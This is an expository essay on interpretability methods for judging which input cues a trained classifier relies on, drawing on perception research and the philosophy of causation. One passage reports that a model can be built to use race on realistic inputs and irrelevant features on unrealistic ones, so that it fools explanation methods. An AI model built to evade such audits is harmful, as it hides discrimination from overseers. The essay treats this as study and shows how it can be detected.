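The paper's experiments support part of this argument. Hase and colleagues trained BERT with ten different seeds on a film-review task and removed the same randomly chosen words in several ways. Replacing the words with a string of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask token. The missing words were identical, so the difference must come from how the networks reacted to the replacements. This is good evidence that the choice of replacement matters, but it doesn't measure how much of an importance score is due to the seed.

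They also compared ordinary networks with networks that had seen such deletions in training, and found that one score changed by as much as 24 points. By their own reasoning, though, these are different models, so the comparison shows that the score depends on what the network saw in training but can't establish what the ordinary network's score should have been.

The premise about expectations is the weakest step. Hase and colleagues take it from the standard description of these methods, and they acknowledge that different groups will understand an explanation differently. An engineer who only wants to know how a network will react to a missing word has no such expectation.

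### From shuffled columns to red circles

None of these experiments used cue conflicts, so applying their results to the red circle is an inference. That inference is stronger for some conflict tests than for others.

This view is strongest for the small grid of colours and shapes, where permutation importance is a conflict test. Shuffling the colours among equal numbers of red squares and blue circles leaves about half the pictures unchanged and turns the rest into blue squares and red circles. If the network follows colour on both of these new combinations, its error rises from 0 to 50%. Shuffling the shapes leaves its error at 0. Colour therefore gets an importance of 50 percentage points and shape gets 0, and colour's entire score comes from pictures that never occurred in training.

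The correlation here is 1, compared with 0.9 in the simulation, and the corners contain no data. The network that gives 3 points for red and 2 for square would get exactly these scores, even though it also uses shape on every red square.

The mask token is a less exact parallel. Training gave the sentiment network no information about what to output for it, whereas red and circles were both common in the classifier's training data, and each came with a consistent label. The classifier's response to a red circle must depend a good deal on that training. But training didn't establish how to combine two familiar properties that indicate opposite labels. So the argument from expectations applies to which cue determines the output when the two conflict, and much less to the fact that the classifier responds to the cues at all.

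There is some direct evidence that unfamiliarity affects the result for photographs. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports tests in which networks trained on ImageNet classified hybrids like the cat with elephant skin. When the networks could use any label they had learned, they named the class of the shape for 4% of the images and the class of the texture for 21% on average, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither cue. When the experimenters allowed only a small set of labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. The paper attributes the low recognition rates to *domain shift*, the difference between the test images and the training photographs.

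These figures suggest that the style-transfer images were less like natural photographs than Geirhos and colleagues had hoped. But the network was still clearly responding to texture, since with a thousand possible labels it would not have picked the texture class for 21% of the images by chance.

If the extrapolation view is right, a colour answer to the red circle doesn't show whether the network used colour alone or both colour and shape on the training pictures. It doesn't follow that the answer is random, that the network made no use of colour in training, or that shape was important. The argument removes a reason to believe that the network used colour alone, but it doesn't support another account.

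### The seed is part of the network

Defenders of conflict tests can reply that the seed's influence does not contaminate the results, because the starting weights helped produce the final weights, and the final weights are the network. If an unlucky seed left one sentiment classifier with a strong association between the mask token and positive or negative sentiment, that association is a real property of the classifier.

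Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, state this reply most precisely. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To test whether an input matters, they set it directly and leave the others unchanged, even if the resulting combination never occurs in the world.

Their example has the same structure as the red squares and blue circles. Two features, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, are each 0 or 1 and always equal, with both values equally common. The function is f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>, which ignores x<sub>2</sub>. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, while the average output is ½. Shapley values divide this difference of ½ between the two features.

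If the calculation considers only combinations that occur in the data, learning that x<sub>2</sub> = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x<sub>1</sub> must also be 1. Each feature then gets ¼, including x<sub>2</sub>, which the function ignores. If the calculation instead fills in x<sub>1</sub> at random while holding x<sub>2</sub> at 1, the expected output stays at ½, so x<sub>2</sub> gets 0 and x<sub>1</sub> gets the full ½. This is the right answer, but reaching it requires the combination (0, 1), which has probability zero. Cues that always agree are completely dependent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the two ways of filling in a missing feature give the same result only when the features are independent.

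The example refutes the claim that off-distribution inputs can never reveal what a function depends on. It is less useful for trained networks because it starts with a formula that is simple everywhere. A function could equal x<sub>1</sub> whenever the features disagree and still compute its answer to (1, 1) from both features, as the network that gives 3 points for colour and 2 for shape does.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice between the two calculations depends on what someone wants to know. They trained a model on loan records to predict who would default, then let hypothetical applicants change the features that an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed explanations that broke the correlations, because those explanations picked out features the model used. In a second experiment,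 they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Explanations that respected the correlations found more of the 40, since a model may use one gene from a correlated group and not another that matters just as much.

A claim about which cue a network relied on is a claim about the model, so under this division it belongs with the loan example, which favours breaking the correlation. But the loan applicants wanted to know what would happen if they changed something, and a conflict response shows that kind of effect directly. Someone asking about ordinary red squares wants to know what caused the answers the network has already given on unchanged inputs.

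The reply about seeds has a stronger version that the mask-token example doesn't show. In the sentiment classifier, the output for a lone mask token need not affect how the network classifies real words, so two networks can differ on it while treating every word alike. With tied cues, the seed may also determine which cue the network learns. Suppose one seed produces a network that labels the red circle A and another produces a network that labels it B. Both may have combined colour and shape in the same way on the training pictures and differ only in the empty corner. Or the first may have learned colour and the second shape, in which case the conflict test has correctly detected a real difference. Both accounts predict disagreement between seeds, so it can't count as evidence for extrapolation until someone has compared the two networks on inputs much closer to an ordinary red square.

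## The view that reliance should be tested close to the training data

Some researchers accept that a network's response to a conflict input is extrapolation, but still think they can measure reliance by testing closer to the training data. They would test a red square that is slightly less red than usual, or slightly rounder at the corners, instead of a red circle. If the change is small enough, the network should still process the input the way it processes ordinary red squares.

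The network that gives 3 points for red and 2 for square shows the appeal of testing close to the training data. Suppose colour runs from 1 (red) to −1 (blue) and shape from 1 (square) to −1 (circle), so that the score is 3 × colour + 2 × shape. An ordinary red square scores 5. Lowering only its colour value to 0.9 reduces the score to 4.7, and lowering only its shape value to 0.9 reduces it to 4.8. Dividing each drop by the 0.1 shift gives the weights, 3 and 2, whereas testing a red circle shows only that colour outweighs shape. The small shifts leave the label at A, so the researcher has to read the score or a probability.

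The method comes from research on how people see depth.

### Measuring the weight of a depth cue

People judge depth from several cues. The marks on a textured surface look more squashed where the surface slants away, marks at different depths move at different speeds when an object turns, and the two eyes get slightly different views. In *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) propose that the visual system estimates depth separately from each cue and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the cues that are more reliable in the scene.

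They measure the weights by *perturbation analysis*. The researcher simulates a surface on which one cue indicates a depth d and the other a slightly different depth, d + Δ. The observer compares it with a second surface on which both cues indicate the same depth, and the researcher adjusts the second surface until the two look equally deep. If m is the matching depth and the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, then

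m = w<sub>1</sub>d + w<sub>2</sub>(d + Δ) = d + w<sub>2</sub>Δ, and so w<sub>2</sub> = (m − d) / Δ.

A cue's weight is the fraction of its shift that appears in the observer's judgement. If one cue indicates 10 cm, the other indicates 11 cm, and the observer's match is 10.3 cm, the second cue has a weight of 0.3. A weight below 0 or above 1 would count against the averaging model.

Brunswik's ratio for size judgements is the same calculation as the one used in perturbation analysis, but with a larger gap between the cues. The gap was 80 mm against 320 mm in the example of the two objects, whereas perturbation analysis deliberately keeps it small.

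The first experiments are in Landy, Maloney and Young, *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*. The observer watched a simulated can rock back and forth. The can was stretched in depth and covered in dark spots. To separate the cues, the researchers computed the spots for a can of one depth and projected them onto a can of another. Motion always indicated 6.6 cm, while texture indicated anything from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The observer's depth matches rose with the depth indicated by texture, along a straight line with a slope of 0.62, which is the weight of texture. When the researchers varied the shapes of the spots at random, so that texture became a poorer guide to depth, its weight fell to 0.41. With more variation, it fell to 0.18.

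An average like this could also come from an observer who follows texture on some trials and motion on the others. That observer's answers would become more scattered as the cues moved apart, and the researchers found no sign of that. (A forced choice between "cat" and "elephant" can't be checked in a comparable way.) However, all the results come from a single observer, who was one of the three researchers.

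*A Perturbation Analysis of Depth-Perception from Combinations of Texture and Motion Cues* (Young, Landy and Maloney, 1993), a fuller study, supports them. It again found that a weighted average fitted the judgements, and that adding noise to either cue shifted weight to the other. In one condition the weight of texture was 0.46. Johnston, Cumming and Landy (1994), in *Integration of Stereopsis and Motion Shape Cues*, paired motion with the difference between the two eyes' views. A weighted average also fitted these results once the model allowed for viewing distance, and observers relied more on the two eyes' views when the motion lasted only two frames.

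So the method measures the weight of texture in a particular display. Like Brunswik's, it doesn't yield one number for how much texture counts in human vision. In some poor-quality displays, the weights of texture and motion added up to clearly less than 1. Landy and colleagues think the observers were falling back on other cues, such as the visible flatness of the screen. Weakening a cue may therefore lead observers to use a third one that the experimenter had not considered.

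### The influence curve

With fixed weights, the judgement would shift in proportion to how far one cue moved from the others. Statisticians often prefer estimates that outliers cannot shift in this way. If five cues put an object at two metres and a sixth puts it at twenty, a plain average gives five metres, which agrees with none of them. A more robust observer would discount the sixth cue.

An *influence curve* plots a single cue's effect on the judgement against the discrepancy between that cue and the others. For a robust observer, the curve starts as a straight line whose slope is the cue's weight. It flattens once the discrepancy exceeds what normal scenes contain, and may then fall back towards zero.

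In the same invented example, suppose the cues indicate 10 and 20 cm, and the observer's match is 10.2 cm. The formula then gives the second cue a weight of 0.2 / 10, or 0.02. A researcher who ran only this test would conclude that the second cue hardly matters, even though its weight is 0.3 when the cues nearly agree, as they do in ordinary viewing.

The evidence is much better for the straight part of the curve than for the bend. In a second experiment on the same observer, the motion cue indicated a depth of 10.9 cm while the texture cue ranged from 4.4 to 17.5 cm. The observer's matches seemed to level off at the largest texture depths, but the researchers did not find the data compelling. A proper test also needs at least three cues, because with only two the observer has no reason to distrust one more than the other.

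As of 1995, Landy and colleagues knew of no such test for depth. The closest was a 1992 experiment by Whitaker and MacVeigh on where people see the centre of a cloud of dots. Moving one dot away from the rest produced a curve of the predicted kind. In the depth experiments, the weights sometimes changed as the conflict grew and sometimes did not. Dosher, Sperling and Wurst found in 1986 that a linear rule worked from agreement to strong conflict, though their observers reported only which way an object was turning, not how deep it looked.

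The case for small shifts is that a large conflict may change the process the researcher wants to measure, and one result doesn't show whether it has. Landy and colleagues give the example of a display by Prazdny, in which the two eyes' views indicate a flat surface while the motion indicates a rotating wire object. Prazdny took the strong impression of depth to mean that motion overrides the other cue. Landy and colleagues showed similar displays to many people, who often said they could see both the flatness and the depth. Landy and colleagues don't object to experiments with large conflicts, but ask that "the results be interpreted with caution".

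### Shuffles that stay near the data

In machine learning, the most direct response to the trouble with permutation importance is to restrict the shuffle. Borgonovo and colleagues do this to keep each new value plausible given the other features in its row. Their main procedure uses ranks to convert every feature to a bell-shaped distribution. It then predicts the chosen feature from the others and shuffles only the residuals, the parts that the predictions miss, among the rows. Finally, it adds the shuffled residuals to the predictions and converts the results back to the original scale.

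If X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> have a correlation of 0.9 and a row has a low X<sub>2</sub>, its new X<sub>1</sub> will usually be low too. The conversion by rank keeps the new values within the range of the old ones. Without it, shuffling residuals can produce values outside that range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones, provided that, after the conversion, the features depend on one another as jointly normal variables do. Real tables may not meet this condition.

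In the ten-feature simulation, the restricted scores of the linear model and the neural network nearly matched the correct values, while the forest's scores varied more. Restriction had a larger effect on the scores for the Boston house-price data. In the linear regression, it nearly eliminated the land-zoning score and cut the crime-rate score from about 95 to 0.65. The property-tax rate and access to highways then scored highest, as they did in the neural network. A second way of generating plausible values left the zoning score at 54, so the choice of method matters a good deal even among methods designed to stay near the data.

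A score for what a feature adds beyond the others shrinks as the features become more correlated. For two normally distributed features in a linear model, the score is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about 2% of the score for independent features. When the cues always agree, each predicts the other perfectly, so every residual is zero and shuffling the residuals changes nothing. On red squares and blue circles, colour and shape would both score 0, even for a network that uses only colour.

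Another index by Borgonovo and colleagues is closer to perturbation analysis. It moves a feature across a narrow interval, divides the change in the prediction by the interval's width, and averages the squares of these slopes. When X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> were correlated at 0.9, this index gave them the same importance as X<sub>3</sub>, X<sub>4</sub> and X<sub>5</sub>, which have the same coefficient. That is the better answer to the question of reliance, because a slope reflects how the model uses a feature, not how much other features could replace it. The values depend, though, on how finely the researcher divides the range.

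### Explanations restricted to the data manifold

A developer can also use a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to hide what it relies on. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can be built to judge real people by race alone but switch to irrelevant features whenever an input looks unrealistic. Methods that estimate Shapley values run the model mostly on such inputs, so they can miss the role of race.

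*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) restricts the calculation to the *data manifold*, the region of the input space that contains realistic cases. To find the effect of fixing some features, the method still fills in the remaining features with values from other cases, but it discards every combination outside the region and averages the model's output over the rest. A second classifier, trained to recognise unrealistic inputs, can identify which combinations fall outside.

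One test of Shapley values restricted to the region near the training data used records of 6,172 defendants from a Florida county. The classifier used only race inside that region and only two made-up columns outside it. Ordinary Shapley values ranked a made-up column first for more defendants than they ranked race first. The restricted version ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first.

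Testing only close to the training data has a drawback, as a simulation shows. The correct output was x<sub>1</sub>, and an irrelevant feature x<sub>2</sub> had a correlation of 0.85 with x<sub>1</sub>. The table gives the share of cases in which each method wrongly ranked x<sub>2</sub> first.

| | Original model | Model altered outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0% | more than 50% |
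| Restricted Shapley values | 4% | about 10% |

The region was meant to hold 99.9% of the data. Taufiq and colleagues describe its size as a trade-off. A smaller region protects better against whatever the model does elsewhere, but it also discards more of the combinations that separate the features.

When two cues always agree in the training data, testing only close to that data excludes every input where they conflict. If the region contains only red squares and blue circles, fixing the colour as red leaves only red squares, and so does fixing the shape as square. Colour and shape then get equal credit for the network's answer, whether it uses one of them or both. Janzing and colleagues objected to the same result in their example.

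The calculation fails when two continuous features are always exactly equal, because there is zero probability that randomly combined values will match. The researcher could widen the region a little, but the added inputs would never have occurred in training.

### Exceptions already in the training set

The inputs closest to the training data are the training examples themselves. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for the cues a text classifier uses, and one step of the search needs no artificial inputs. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

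A negation word in the second sentence, such as "never" or "no", makes a contradiction more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the sample used to check the cues, about 53% of the pairs with this cue were contradictions. The other 47% are natural exceptions, in which the cue points to one label and the correct answer is another. The researchers compare two rates:

- how often the network answers "contradiction" on these exceptions
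- how often it gives that answer when the cue is absent

If the first rate is significantly higher, the cue passes the screen.

When conflict inputs come from the training set, the network has already trained on each of them with the correct label. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain its errors on them, and the network has had every chance to learn not to follow the cue there. This makes a raised error rate stronger evidence that it relied on the cue, and a normal error rate weaker evidence that it didn't.

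All ten cues that Ravuru and Srivastava tested passed the screen on both networks. They then had one language model rewrite sentences to remove a cue without changing the relation between the sentences, and had another check the result. They counted a cue as used if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average. Nine cues met this standard for BERT, but only six did for RoBERTa.

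Removing a simple overlap in words lowered BERT's probability of "implies" by 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points.

The cue that failed on both networks combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Its reported average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, but the cue occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed for lack of examples. RoBERTa's other three failures are stronger evidence against the screen, because those cues had passed it, yet removing them shifted the probability by less than three points.

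Ravuru and Srivastava note that screening does not establish causation, because the exceptions may differ from other examples in ways besides the cue. One of those three cues requires a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. Every example with this cue therefore contains a negation, so a network that responded only to negation could pass the screen for both this cue and the negation cue.

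The rewritten sentences are better evidence of causation, but they are new inputs, even though they read like ordinary English. In a check of 100, 94 had kept the correct label. Rewriting also removes cues that occur together all at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each cue contributes.

### When the cues never disagree

Screening on exceptions works only if the training data contains some. If the cues match in 95% of training pictures, a set of 20,000 contains about a thousand conflict inputs to examine. But if every picture is a red square or a blue circle, there are none, and adding some would mean training a different network.

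Small shifts are still possible, but they are much less justified. Human observers' estimates from each depth cue contain some error, so the cues differ slightly in almost any scene, and an experimenter who adds a centimetre stays within everyday experience. But if colour and shape have always matched exactly, the classifier has never encountered a disagreement, and the training examples constrain its response to a 1% mismatch no more than its response to a red circle.

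Suppose a second network computes 2 × colour + 3 × shape. It gives the same score as the first network whenever colour and shape have the same value, as they do in every training picture. A small shift in colour distinguishes the two networks and correctly measures the weight each gives to colour. But both networks fit the training examples equally well, so however small the shift is, the weights must come from the networks' inductive bias and random seeds.

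Nor does a small shift guarantee a sensible measurement. Consider a network with the score

3 × colour + 2 × shape + 0.1 × sin(100 × (colour − shape)), with the angle in radians.

The last term is zero whenever the cues agree, so this network also matches the first one on all the training pictures. The term never adds or subtracts more than 0.1, so the network still labels the red circle A. But the term is steep where the cues agree, so a test that shifts them only slightly would suggest weights of 13 for colour and −8 for shape. In this case the full conflict is a better guide to the network's general behaviour than the test closest to the training data.

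The range check from the depth experiments would flag this example because one weight is negative, but it would miss a gentler ripple that changed the weights to 4 and 1. Repeating the measurement with shifts of several sizes is a better safeguard, since a ripple makes the measured weights vary with the size of the shift. The example is artificial, but image classifiers can be sensitive to tiny changes, which is why adversarial training exists.

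Colour and shape are rarely tied so exactly in real training pictures. Some red squares are a little orange and some have slightly rounded corners. These two variations may be unrelated, in which case small shifts of this kind lie within the training distribution. However, all of these pictures are labelled A, so the network learns from them that minor variations don't change the label, but it doesn't learn how much colour and shape should each count in deciding between A and B.

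### From a small shift to a full conflict

Even an accurate local weight may not predict behaviour in a full conflict. The invented observer gives the second cue a weight of 0.3 when the cues differ by one centimetre but almost ignores it when they differ by ten. Conversely, a network might give shape more weight than colour when the cues nearly agree, but follow colour alone once they differ by more than a set amount. Shape would then have more influence in every test that used a small shift, but the network would still label the red circle A.

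Small shifts are more useful for the question of random seeds. Suppose two networks trained from different seeds give the red circle different labels. If small shifts around an ordinary red square show that both networks give colour and shape the same weight, they probably treat the training pictures alike and differ only on pictures further from the training data. If the weights already differ near the red square, the seeds have probably led the networks to use colour and shape differently on the training pictures themselves.

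The researcher can then trace an influence curve for each network by turning the red square into a red circle in small steps. If the network weights the cues the same way along the whole path, the conflict response is a fair guide to how it combines them near its training data. If the weighting changes partway, the curve shows how large the mismatch has to be before the conflict test starts to measure something else.

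## What "relied on" can mean

Tests with small shifts and tests with full conflicts can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and both can be correct, partly because "the network relied on colour" has several meanings. The table lists four of them, each with the comparison that would show whether it holds for a red square.

| Sense | Question about a cue | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
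| Effect | Would the output change if this cue changed and everything else stayed fixed? | The same square painted blue |
| Information | How does the expected output change when someone learns this cue's value, given how the cues go together in the data? | A guess at the output before and after learning that the picture is red |
| Retraining cost | Would a network trained without this cue have done worse? | A second network, trained on grey pictures |
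| Internal use | Does information from this cue produce the output inside the network on training inputs? | The same red square, with the colour information blocked on its way through the network |

A network that outputs A for red and B for blue, and contains nothing that responds to shape, gets a different answer in almost every row. It relied on colour in the senses of internal use and effect, since painting a red square blue changes the output and rounding its corners doesn't. In the sense of information, it relied on colour and shape equally, because knowing that the picture contains a square predicts the output as well as knowing that it is red. In the sense of retraining cost, it relied on neither cue, because this network makes no errors using colour alone, and one trained on grey squares and grey circles would make none using shape alone.

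These senses of "relied on" sometimes agree. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, compare several definitions of an irrelevant feature and prove when they are equivalent. For example, when the outcome is an exact and fairly smooth function of the features, and no feature is determined by the rest, a feature has no effect on the outcome if and only if it adds no information once the others are known. With only red squares and blue circles, color and shape determine each other, so the last condition fails completely. Conflict tests are therefore most common where the meaning of "relied on" matters most.

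### Four functions that fit the same training pictures

Let s be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, and let t be 1 for red and 0 for blue. An output of 1 means A and 0 means B. The training pictures, written as (s, t), are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and all four functions below classify both correctly.

| Function | Blue circle (0, 0) | Red square (1, 1) | Blue square (1, 0) | Red circle (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
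| s alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of s and t | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Maximum of s and t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum of s and t is the rule "A for anything red or square". A researcher who tests only blue squares can't distinguish this rule from "s alone", and one who tests only red circles can't distinguish it from "t alone".

The two directions of conflict need separate reporting, because pooling the results can give different networks the same shape share. A network that computes the maximum outputs A for the blue square, which matches the shape, and A for the red circle, which matches the colour, so its shape share is 50%. A network that computes the average and picks a label at random when the result is ½ also has a shape share of about 50%, but it does not favour A overall.

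The average and the maximum can also be impossible to distinguish from labels alone. If the network outputs A whenever its score is at least ½, the two functions agree on the label for each of the four pictures and differ only in their scores.

A forest of decision trees can use two cues even if each tree uses only one. Raskutti and colleagues consider decision trees trained on two identical binary features. A split on either feature reduces the error equally, so the program has to break the tie, and different trees in a forest may end up with different features. If half the trees split on shape and half on colour, the forest outputs ½ for both conflict pictures.

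Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term *equivalence class* in *Position* for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The four functions are an equivalence class for anyone who can show the network only red squares and blue circles. A conflict picture reveals differences between the functions, as the magnet does between the filings.

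### When either cue would have been enough

The maximum is a problem for the effect sense. It outputs 1 for a red square, a blue square, or a red circle, and 0 only for a blue circle. Starting from a red square, changing one cue at a time would suggest that neither affects the output, although together they determine it completely.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breakage doesn't depend on either one individually, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller worries that researchers who disable the parts of a network one at a time will miss parts that do the same job.

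Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a suspected cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. For cues, this means starting from both kinds of training picture, blue circles and red squares. The maximum outputs 0 for a blue circle, and changing either colour or shape alone raises the output to 1. It outputs 1 for a red square, and changing either cue alone has no effect.

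Both comparisons use the same conflict pictures. A blue square is a red square with its colour changed, and it is also a blue circle with its shape changed. If a network labels it A, changing the red square's colour made no difference, but changing the blue circle's shape did. A statement about a feature's effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting picture.

Small shifts have the same problem. Suppose shape can take any value between 0 and 1. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9 on a red square leaves the maximum of color and shape at 1, so shape gets a weight of 0. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 on a blue circle raises the maximum to 0.1, so shape gets a weight of 1. With the average of color and shape, shape gets a weight of ½ on both inputs.

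In a variant that philosophers call *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. A network could work in a similar way if it used colour whenever a picture had any, and shape only when the picture was grey. It would answer A for a red square because of the colour. Painting the square blue would change the answer to B, but painting it grey would leave the answer at A because the network would then use shape. A suppression test would show that the network doesn't need colour, and a conflict test would show that colour determines the answer. Both findings are correct, but the conflict test comes closer to describing what happened on the training pictures.

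Mueller points to known cases of preemption in language models, where a backup component takes over when researchers disable the main one. As of 2024, no one had confirmed a case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. If the contributions of cues also add up, networks resemble the average more often than the maximum.

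But labels are coarser than scores, so a network's label can be overdetermined even when its score is the sum of the cues' contributions. The network that gives 3 points for red and 2 for square still outputs A if a red square loses either its colour or its outline, although both cues contributed to the original score.

### Setting a cue and learning about it

Shapley values divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features by adding them one at a time. The difference between effect and information is behind a long dispute over what to assume about the features not yet added.

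*Interventional* Shapley values fill in missing features with random values from the data, regardless of the values of the features already present. *Conditional* Shapley values use only values that occur alongside those present features' values in the data. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, where f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub> and the two inputs are always equal, only the conditional version gives credit to x<sub>2</sub>.

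The argument began with SHAP, a popular software package for explaining predictions. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined its values conditionally in 2017, but the software approximated them by treating the features as independent, which amounts to the interventional calculation. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that this approximation can produce very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, and they developed better approximations of the conditional values. They reasoned that a set of known features should be valued at the best guess of the model's prediction from those features alone. The conditional expectation is that guess if "best" means having the smallest expected squared error.

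Janzing and colleagues replied that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong, because finding out what an input does requires setting it, not just observing it. Someone who sees that a training picture is red also learns that it shows a square, but painting a picture red doesn't change the shape it shows.

The two calculations give different results for the network that gives 3 points for red and 2 for square. A red square scores 5, and the average training picture scores 0. The interventional values are 3 for colour and 2 for shape, the same as the weights. The conditional values are 2.5 each. Either cue is enough to infer the other, so the first one considered gets credit for all 5 points and the second gets none, and averaging over both orders gives 2.5. A network that gave 5 points for red and none for square would have the same conditional values.

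The four functions of s and t give the same pattern. For a red square, the output is 1 and the average output over the training pictures is ½, leaving a difference of ½ to divide.

| Function | Interventional credit (s, t) | Conditional credit (s, t) |
|---|---|---|
| s alone | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| t alone | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| Average | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Maximum | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |

Every entry in the conditional column must be the same, because the four functions differ only on conflict pictures and the calculation never uses those. A conflict test therefore cannot measure reliance in the sense of information. It also isn't needed, because the training data determine this kind of reliance once a network labels every red square and blue circle correctly.

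The interventional calculation does use conflict pictures, but it compresses the results and assigns the same credits to the average and the maximum. A researcher who has already run the network on both conflict pictures would lose information by reporting only the Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues give a real example of a feature that receives credit without affecting a model's predictions. They used health-survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model never received body mass index, so that feature could not affect its predictions and had an interventional value of zero. Body mass index still had a nonzero conditional value, and including it in the explanation lowered the credit of the other features.

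Chen and colleagues see a use for this when a company removes a sensitive attribute from its model, because a conditional value can reveal that the remaining features stand in for it. For tied cues, though, a conditional value gives credit to shape because the squares were red, so it reflects only the correlation that the experimenter built into the data.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both calculations have serious problems. The conditional version requires a model of how the features are related, and the interventional version runs the network on inputs outside its training distribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which also credits a feature for effects that pass through other features. If a larger waist raises blood pressure, for instance, waist size would receive some of the credit for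 blood pressure. Changing the colour of a picture does not change the shape in it, so for red squares and blue circles this version would give the same result as the interventional one.

Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods may be measuring reliance in different senses, so their disagreement doesn't prove that any of them failed.

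### Training again without the cue

Retraining cost is a property of the learning task rather than of any one network. Raskutti and colleagues define it as

(lowest error achievable without the feature) − (lowest error achievable with it),

where "achievable" refers to a chosen family of models. *Leave-one-covariate-out* importance estimates this by deleting a column of the data, training again and comparing the errors.

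For red squares and blue circles, accuracy is 50% with neither cue and 100% with colour, shape or both. Deleting one cue while the other remains does not lower accuracy, so colour and shape both score zero. A Shapley value instead averages the gain from adding each cue over both orders. The first cue added raises accuracy by 50 percentage points and the second by none, so each cue scores 25. "The network needed neither" and "the cues mattered equally" are two summaries of the same four accuracies. Neither depends on which cue a given network follows, and a researcher could work out both before training it.

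Retraining without a redundant cue can still increase the error if the learner can't use the alternative. In an example by Raskutti and colleagues, x<sub>1</sub> is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x<sub>2</sub> is the square of x<sub>1</sub>, and the outcome equals x<sub>2</sub>. Since x<sub>2</sub> can be calculated from x<sub>1</sub>, it adds no information. But a linear model that receives only x<sub>1</sub> cannot square it, so its best prediction is always ⅓, with an average squared error of about 0.09. A linear model that also receives x<sub>2</sub> makes no error.

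Image classifiers can have the same limitation. Geirhos and colleagues restricted some networks to patches nine pixels wide. Those networks could hardly have switched from texture to outlines, because an outline doesn't fit in a patch that small. Texture was indispensable to them, but it may not have been to a standard ResNet-50.

A conflict test examines a network that has already been trained, so it cannot measure how well a network would perform if retrained without one of the cues. Retraining a network on grey pictures reveals little about what the original network did when it had both cues, because the retrained network has only shape to go by. Retraining can still rule out one explanation for why a network follows colour in a conflict test, which is that it could not learn to use shape. This explanation fails if a second network of the same design learns the grey pictures easily.

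### The toy that sorts balls by size

Philosophers of biology have argued over the same problem, with traits in place of cues. When two traits always occur together, natural selection may favour the animals that have both, and biologists want to know which trait caused the advantage. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain the distinction between a trait that causes the advantage and one that only accompanies it.

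*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having several levels with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. It contains balls of different sizes, and the smallest balls are the green ones. After a good shake, only these reach the lowest level. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through the holes.

A list of the balls that reached the bottom would not show whether the toy sorts by size or colour, because "small balls fall" and "green balls fall" fit the list equally well. The holes show that it sorts by size, since they stop any ball that is too wide, whatever its colour. A large green ball would therefore stay at the top, and a small red one would fall. Anyone who has examined the toy can make these predictions about conflict inputs without having such balls to test.

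The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the distinction was more problematic than it looked. In *Against Darwinism*, he traced the difficulty to theories that are *intensional*. In an intensional statement, replacing one description with another that fits exactly the same things can make a true statement false. Every small ball in the toy is green and every green ball is small, but "the toy selects for smallness" is true and "the toy selects for greenness" is false. "The network relied on colour" is also intensional, so it can be true while "the network relied on shape" is false, even when every red thing in the training set is square.

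In a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor later argued that even a complete description of the mechanism does not settle what the toy sorts for. Someone sifting flour wants what falls through, while someone panning for gold wants what stays behind. On this view, what a machine sorts for depends on what its user intends.

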